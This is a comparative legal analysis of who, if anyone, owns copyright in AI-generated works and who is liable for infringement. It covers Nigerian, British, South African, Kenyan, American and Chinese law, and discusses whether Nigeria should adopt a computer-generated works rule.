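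Treating a human or a company as the author of an AI-generated work would address several problems. A court could check whether the author qualified for protection in Nigeria, and someone could enforce the copyright. The usual copyright term could apply if the author was human, but legislators would still need to set a fixed term for text, music and pictures if the author was a company.

The main weakness is the word "or", which doesn't settle who owns a work when one party owns the system and another operates it. Suppose a designer in Abuja pays a monthly fee to use a foreign company's image generator, which runs on the company's servers. Both could claim the picture. Giving the rights to the company could leave it with rights in millions of pictures its staff had never seen. If the designer gets them instead, even a one-line prompt would be rewarded.

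Adaka and Olubiyi's abstract proposes that AI systems be authors and their owners hold the rights, but their recommendations would make the owner or operator the author. The second version is simpler because it avoids giving rights to a machine and then transferring them. The proposal refers to section 51 of the repealed Copyright Act, so legislators would now have to amend the definition of "author" in section 108 of the 2022 Act instead. Olubiyi wrote the textbook with Oriakhogba, but Oriakhogba did not write this proposal.

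Olowononi and Eletta propose a new kind of legal person, the Artificial Intelligence Legal Entity (AiLE), an idea they take from an article by Atif Aziz. It would work somewhat like a company. The programmers, users, companies and the AI system itself would be its stakeholders, and an agreement between them would set out how it operated. The entity would own the output, divide the benefits according to each stakeholder's involvement and be liable for any infringement. Artists whose work was used to train the system might also receive a share.

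The most attractive part of this plan is that it includes artists, since the other proposals offer them nothing. But it would be difficult to run, because a popular system may have millions of users and be trained on works by millions of people, and someone would have to decide what each contribution was worth. Making the AI system a stakeholder also brings back the problem that the entity was meant to solve, because the system cannot sign the agreement or receive a payment. An ordinary company could hold rights for the human participants, but legislators would first have to create those rights.

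Chijioke Okorie, an intellectual property scholar at the University of Pretoria, focuses instead on strategies "beyond intellectual property protection" in her chapter of the book that Ncube and colleagues edited. The chapter discusses South Africa's National Development Plan and has a section headed "Intellectual property should not restrict innovations in artificial intelligence". If existing rights already hinder people who develop AI, new rights in AI output could add to the problem. In the preface, Oriakhogba and the other editors write that the legal questions about AI mainly concern regulation and reducing harm, and they do not mention ownership of AI output.

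### Liability for infringement

Another reason to identify an author or inventor is to hold someone responsible. Okorie criticized the DABUS grant partly on this ground in *Artificial Intelligence system as inventor in South African patent application* (The IPKat, 2021). According to Adaka and Olubiyi, who agree with her, she argued that naming an inventor also helps to assign liability for harm and for choices made about the invention. An AI system cannot take on that liability.

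Mukwevho and Oriakhogba think developing and training AI, and using it to invent, will inevitably involve some unauthorized use of patented material. They ask whether the developer, the owner, the user or the AI system should be liable, and they analyze this through causation in delict, the South African law of civil wrongs.

South African courts generally ask whether the harm would have occurred without the defendant's conduct, and then whether the connection is close enough to justify liability. With AI, the result could depend on what the user asked for. If a user tells a system to design a copy of a patented pump and then manufactures it, the user's part in the infringement is obvious. If the user asks for any efficient pump and the system reproduces a patented design from its training data, the developer's choices matter more.

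Section 36 of Nigeria's Copyright Act covers anyone who does an infringing act without the owner's permission or causes "any person" to do it. An AI system is not a person, so a claimant would do better to argue that the user copied the work by using the system. Suppose a trader asks an AI system for a copy of a living artist's painting and prints the result on T-shirts for sale. The trader is liable for making and selling the copies, whoever owns the AI-generated picture and even if no one does.

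The need for someone to sue is therefore a weak reason to create ownership of AI output. Legislators could set liability rules separately, especially for cases where a system copies a work without the user's knowledge. Adaka and Olubiyi suggest that the owner should be vicariously liable, meaning responsible for the system's infringement as an employer may be for an employee's. They also suggest banning the use of an infringing system for a set period, which they compare to a jail term. The ban would penalize the system's owners and users, including users who had done nothing wrong.

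## How other African and common-law countries answer the question

Nigeria has no special rule for a text or picture that a computer produces without a human author. The UK, South Africa and Kenya do, and they treat the person who arranged for the work's creation as its author. American courts require a human author, while Chinese courts have protected some AI images because of the choices users made in generating them. None of these countries treats an AI system as an author.

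The table compares how each country would probably treat the picture of a Kano market at sunset that a user made with a one-line prompt and published unchanged.

| Country | Main rule | Copyright in the picture? | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | Some effort must give the work an original character | Probably not | Nobody |
| United Kingdom | The author is whoever made the necessary arrangements | Yes, for 50 years, if a court accepts that it is original | Usually the user |
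| South Africa | Same definition of author as the UK | Unsettled | Arguably the user |
| Kenya | Same definition of author, but a tribunal has asked for human effort | Doubtful | The user, if anyone |
| United States | The author must be human | No | Nobody |
| China | The user's choices can make the image original | Doubtful, because the user made so few | The user, if anyone |

### The British rule on computer-generated works

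Section 9(3) of the UK's *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988* covers literary, dramatic, musical and artistic works that a computer generates "in circumstances such that there is no human author". It treats the person who undertakes "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work" as the author. According to the UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), ministers wanted people to invest in AI with confidence and had in mind products such as weather maps, statistical data and the output of expert systems, which were costly to make in the 1980s.

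The government thinks the person who entered the prompt will usually be the author when a general-purpose AI system produces the output. The user would therefore own the Kano picture. The company that built and runs the system could argue that it made the more important arrangements, and no case law settles the point.

Computer-generated works get less protection than works made by humans. Their copyright lasts 50 years from the end of the year the work was made, so a picture generated in 2026 would be free to use from 2077. If a human painted a similar picture in 2026 and died in 2060, copyright would last until the end of 2130. The person who made the arrangements also has no right to be identified as author or director, and section 81 of the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988* excludes the right to object to derogatory treatment of the work.

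The rule is hard to reconcile with the British test of originality, which developed after Parliament passed the 1988 Act. Under this test, a work must be its author's own intellectual creation, meaning that it expresses the author's creative choices and has a "personal touch". If a user makes enough creative choices for a picture to pass the test, the picture has a human author and is not computer-generated. If the user makes too few, the picture may not be original, so on a strict reading section 9(3) would never apply.

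The government accepts that this looks like a contradiction, but doubts that a court would leave the rule with no effect, since Parliament clearly intended it to have one. A court might ask only whether the system had copied the picture from an earlier work, which is closer to the older English approach. That would preserve the rule, but it would set a lower standard of originality for machines than for people.

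### The British plan to repeal it

In March 2026, the UK government proposed to remove the protection. It had found little evidence that anyone used the rule or that it affected creativity and innovation. AI can now produce such works cheaply and in large quantities, so the original reason for the rule may no longer apply. The government also noted that the United States and China attract more AI investment than the UK without an equivalent rule.

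In the consultation, 78% of the online respondents who answered the questions on computer-generated works opposed keeping the protection. That figure partly reflects the large number of responses from the creative industries, but AI companies also did little to defend the rule. OpenAI said repeal would not affect it because it does not claim copyright in its systems' output. However, 41% of the respondents who answered a question about the effect on their own organization expected repeal to harm it.

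Repeal of section 9(3) was still only a proposal in late 2026, so the section appears to remain in force. On 13 October, Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the parliamentary committee on culture, media and sport, wrote in the House of Commons letter *AI and copyright* (2026) that the government had yet to say what regulatory action it intended to take, and asked which minister was now responsible for the subject. Her questions covered labelling, licensing and digital replicas of performers, but not computer-generated works, which suggests that repeal is not a priority.

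Repeal would bring British law closer to Nigeria's. The UK also protects films and sound recordings regardless of human creativity, and the government says this would continue for AI-generated ones. An AI video could then have copyright while a still picture from the same prompt had none, as could happen under a literal reading of the Nigerian Act.

### South Africa

South Africa added the British wording to its Copyright Act in 1992. In the text that WIPO publishes, the wording covers computer-generated literary, dramatic, musical and artistic works, and computer programs. The Act requires every kind of work to be original, including films and sound recordings. An AI-generated video must therefore be original to qualify for copyright in South Africa, which Nigeria does not require.

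The South African Act does not define "computer-generated", whereas the British Act limits the term to works with no human author. A South African court could therefore treat a picture as computer-generated even if the user had contributed something to it, and count that contribution towards originality. This would avoid the British contradiction but make it harder to distinguish AI-generated works from AI-assisted ones.

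South African lawyers are fairly optimistic that copyright can protect AI-generated works. In *Trade Marks & Copyright 2025*, Barreiro, du Plessis and colleagues (2025) treat an image from an AI platform as a computer-generated artistic work and argue that the person who entered the prompt may be its author. The law firm Werksmans thinks AI-generated content could qualify for copyright if a human directed the process. It is debatable whether a one-sentence prompt about a market in Kano amounts to direction.

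Academics are more cautious. Singh (2025), in *Whose Work is it Anyway*, describes the South African position as unclear because the courts have not yet considered it, and suggests that the law may need to specify how much human input makes a user the author. Khan and Gotora (2023), in *One (innovation) flew over the law's head*, argue that South Africa may lack an adequate legal structure for non-human authors. The definition of computer-generated works avoids part of that problem by giving authorship to a person, but the works must still be original.

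South Africa's unexamined DABUS patent did not change who counts as an author under the country's Copyright Act. People sometimes confuse patents with copyright and claim that South Africa recognizes AI as an author.

### Kenya

Kenya's *Copyright Act* (2001) defines the author of a computer-generated work in nearly the same way as South Africa's, as the person who undertook the necessary arrangements. Kenya is the most useful comparison for a Nigerian reader because it combines this rule with an originality test of "sufficient effort", the phrase Nigeria used until 2022.

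The only Kenyan decision on the subject, *Aryeh Movement Limited v Akoth* (2025), did not apply the rule. Cynthia Akoth had complained to the Kenya Copyright Board that a company, Aryeh Movement, had registered her books in its own name. The Board told them to agree on how to share the copyright, or it would cancel the registration. Kenya's Copyright Tribunal set that decision aside because the Board had no power to resolve a disputed registration.

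AI became an issue in the case because Aryeh described Akoth as a scriptwriter who had also illustrated the books with AI-generated images. The Tribunal observed that AI-generated parts of a work have no copyright in Kenya unless the author can show enough human intervention or effort to give the work an original character. The Kano picture would probably not qualify for copyright under that approach.

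The Tribunal's observation is weak authority. Neither side had produced the books, so the Tribunal made no finding about them, and it did not need to discuss AI to decide the appeal. It stated that the Kenyan Act does not address AI-generated works, and it quoted the British rule in section 9(3) without mentioning the matching definition in Kenya's Act. A later court that considered the definition could reach a different result.

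If the picture did have copyright, the user might not keep it. Kenyan law transfers copyright to the employer when an employee makes a work in the course of employment, and to the client when someone commissions it, unless the parties agree otherwise. In Nigeria, a private employer or client would usually need an agreement to become the owner.

### The American requirement of a human author

Thaler also tested copyright law in the United States in 2019, when he applied to register "A Recent Entrance to Paradise", a picture generated by another of his AI systems, the Creativity Machine. The law firm Sterne Kessler, in *Cert Denied, But One Thing Is Cert-ain*, notes that he listed the machine as the sole author and himself only as the owner. The Copyright Office refused to register the picture because no human had created it.

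Thaler argued that he owned the copyright because he owned the machine, and also relied on the American work-made-for-hire rule. A federal court rejected his claim in 2023. In March 2025, the appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld that decision and ruled that a work must be "authored in the first instance by a human being". On 2 March 2026, the Supreme Court declined without comment to hear his appeal, as Bomboy (2026) reports in *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*.

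That ended Thaler's case, but the Supreme Court did not endorse the lower court's reasoning. Morgan Lewis, in *Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted Works* (2026), points out that the Court could still consider the human-authorship requirement in a future case. The ruling also does little to settle whether users can be authors because of their prompts, since Thaler had told the Copyright Office that the machine worked autonomously.

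The Copyright Office addressed those users in a January 2025 report. It concluded that, with the AI tools then generally available, people who only wrote prompts did not control the output enough to be its authors. Nobody would therefore hold copyright in the Kano picture. But a person can have copyright in a creative arrangement of AI-generated material, or in original changes to it. The UK Government reports that the Office has registered hundreds of works containing some AI-generated material. Applicants must disclose any such material that is more than trivial and describe what the human author contributed.

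A picture made from a one-line prompt gets no copyright in the United States and probably none in Nigeria, but the reasons differ. Nigeria's Copyright Act lets a company be an author, so a Nigerian court could not simply adopt the American requirement that every author be human. It could still refuse copyright by finding that the user's effort did not give the picture its original character.

### China's focus on the user's choices

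China has no rule for computer-generated works, but its courts have been more willing to treat a user as an author, as the Beijing Internet Court did in *Li v Liu* (2023). The UK Government describes another case in which the plaintiff generated an image and then edited it with ordinary software. Two businesses used the image and an adaptation of it without permission, and both had to pay compensation.

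The difference between the US and Chinese approaches would matter most to someone who revised the Kano prompt twenty times before choosing a picture. The US Copyright Office might still say that the system determined the expression, while a Chinese court could treat the revisions as creative choices.

Oriakhogba's podcast covers China, but the Society of Artificial Intelligence and Law's description names no Chinese case.

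### Recent African proposals

Kenya may soon replace its rule. In March 2026, the Kenya Copyright Board released a draft Copyright and Related Rights Bill for public consultation. *Kenya Introduces New Copyright Bill*, by the law firm Adams & Adams, lists the authorship and ownership of AI-generated works among the subjects the bill addresses. A separate intellectual property bill would answer by statute the question that Thaler raised with DABUS. According to CM Advocates' *Key Implications of the Intellectual Property Bill, 2026*, it would exclude AI-generated inventions from patent protection but allow patents for AI-assisted ones if a human made the essential inventive contribution.

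CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, has proposed guidance for the whole continent. Its 2026 brief, *Rethinking Ownership, Authorship, and Value Creation in Intellectual Property Policy*, recommends that governments treat AI systems as tools and clarify how ownership, responsibility and liability fall on people and institutions. This rules out the AI system as owner but leaves open whether the owner should be the user, the developer or the company that runs the system.

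The brief is more specific about what goes into AI systems. It argues that African data, labour and cultural resources help create value that companies elsewhere often capture, so it recommends licences that share revenue with African data owners and enforceable rules on consent and payment for the use of Indigenous knowledge. A Nigerian weaver whose community's patterns helped train an image generator might gain more from these measures than from any rule about who owns the generator's pictures.

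The closest link to Oriakhogba is a policy chapter he wrote with Ncube and two other colleagues. CIPIT cites it in support of balanced intellectual property laws that use exceptions and licensing to help people develop AI in Africa. This shared position concerns intellectual property in general and does not settle who should own AI output.

### Whether Nigeria should adopt a computer-generated works rule

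A rule like the British one would make Nigerian law more consistent. The Copyright Act already treats the person who arranges for a film or sound recording to be made as its author, and legislators could extend this to text, music and pictures. A fixed term would also settle how long the copyright lasts.

The rule would fit Nigeria's originality test better than it fits the UK's. The Nigerian test does not require a personal touch, so a court could more easily accept that a work without a human author was original. Legislators should still specify whose effort counts. Otherwise a Nigerian court might require human effort despite the rule, as the Kenyan tribunal did. Legislators would also need to exclude moral rights, or a user could object that someone had damaged his honour by distorting a machine-made picture.

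The case against a Nigerian rule like the UK's, which protects computer-generated works, is stronger than the case for one. The UK has had its rule for almost four decades, and there is little evidence that it does any good. Similar rules in India, New Zealand, Hong Kong and Singapore are largely untested in court. Because Nigerian copyright arises automatically, a new rule could give someone exclusive rights in every unedited picture as soon as a system produced it. An illustrator in Lagos who wanted to adapt one would have to find out who typed the prompt and ask for permission, even though that person had put almost nothing into making it.

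No known work by Oriakhogba supports or opposes such a rule. He objected that the DABUS decisions departed from the wording of the statute, but that objection would not apply if legislators changed the wording. His argument about balance could count against rights in unedited AI output, though this is an inference from his work on patents.

Some respondents to the British consultation suggested a weaker right that would protect only the recorded form of the work, generally for two to ten years. This would do less harm than a 50-year copyright, but the evidence that Nigeria needs it is no better. Legislators who mainly want certainty could amend the Act to say that text, music and pictures with no human creative contribution have no copyright, while AI-assisted works can qualify. They would then have to decide whether to apply the same rule to videos and sound recordings.
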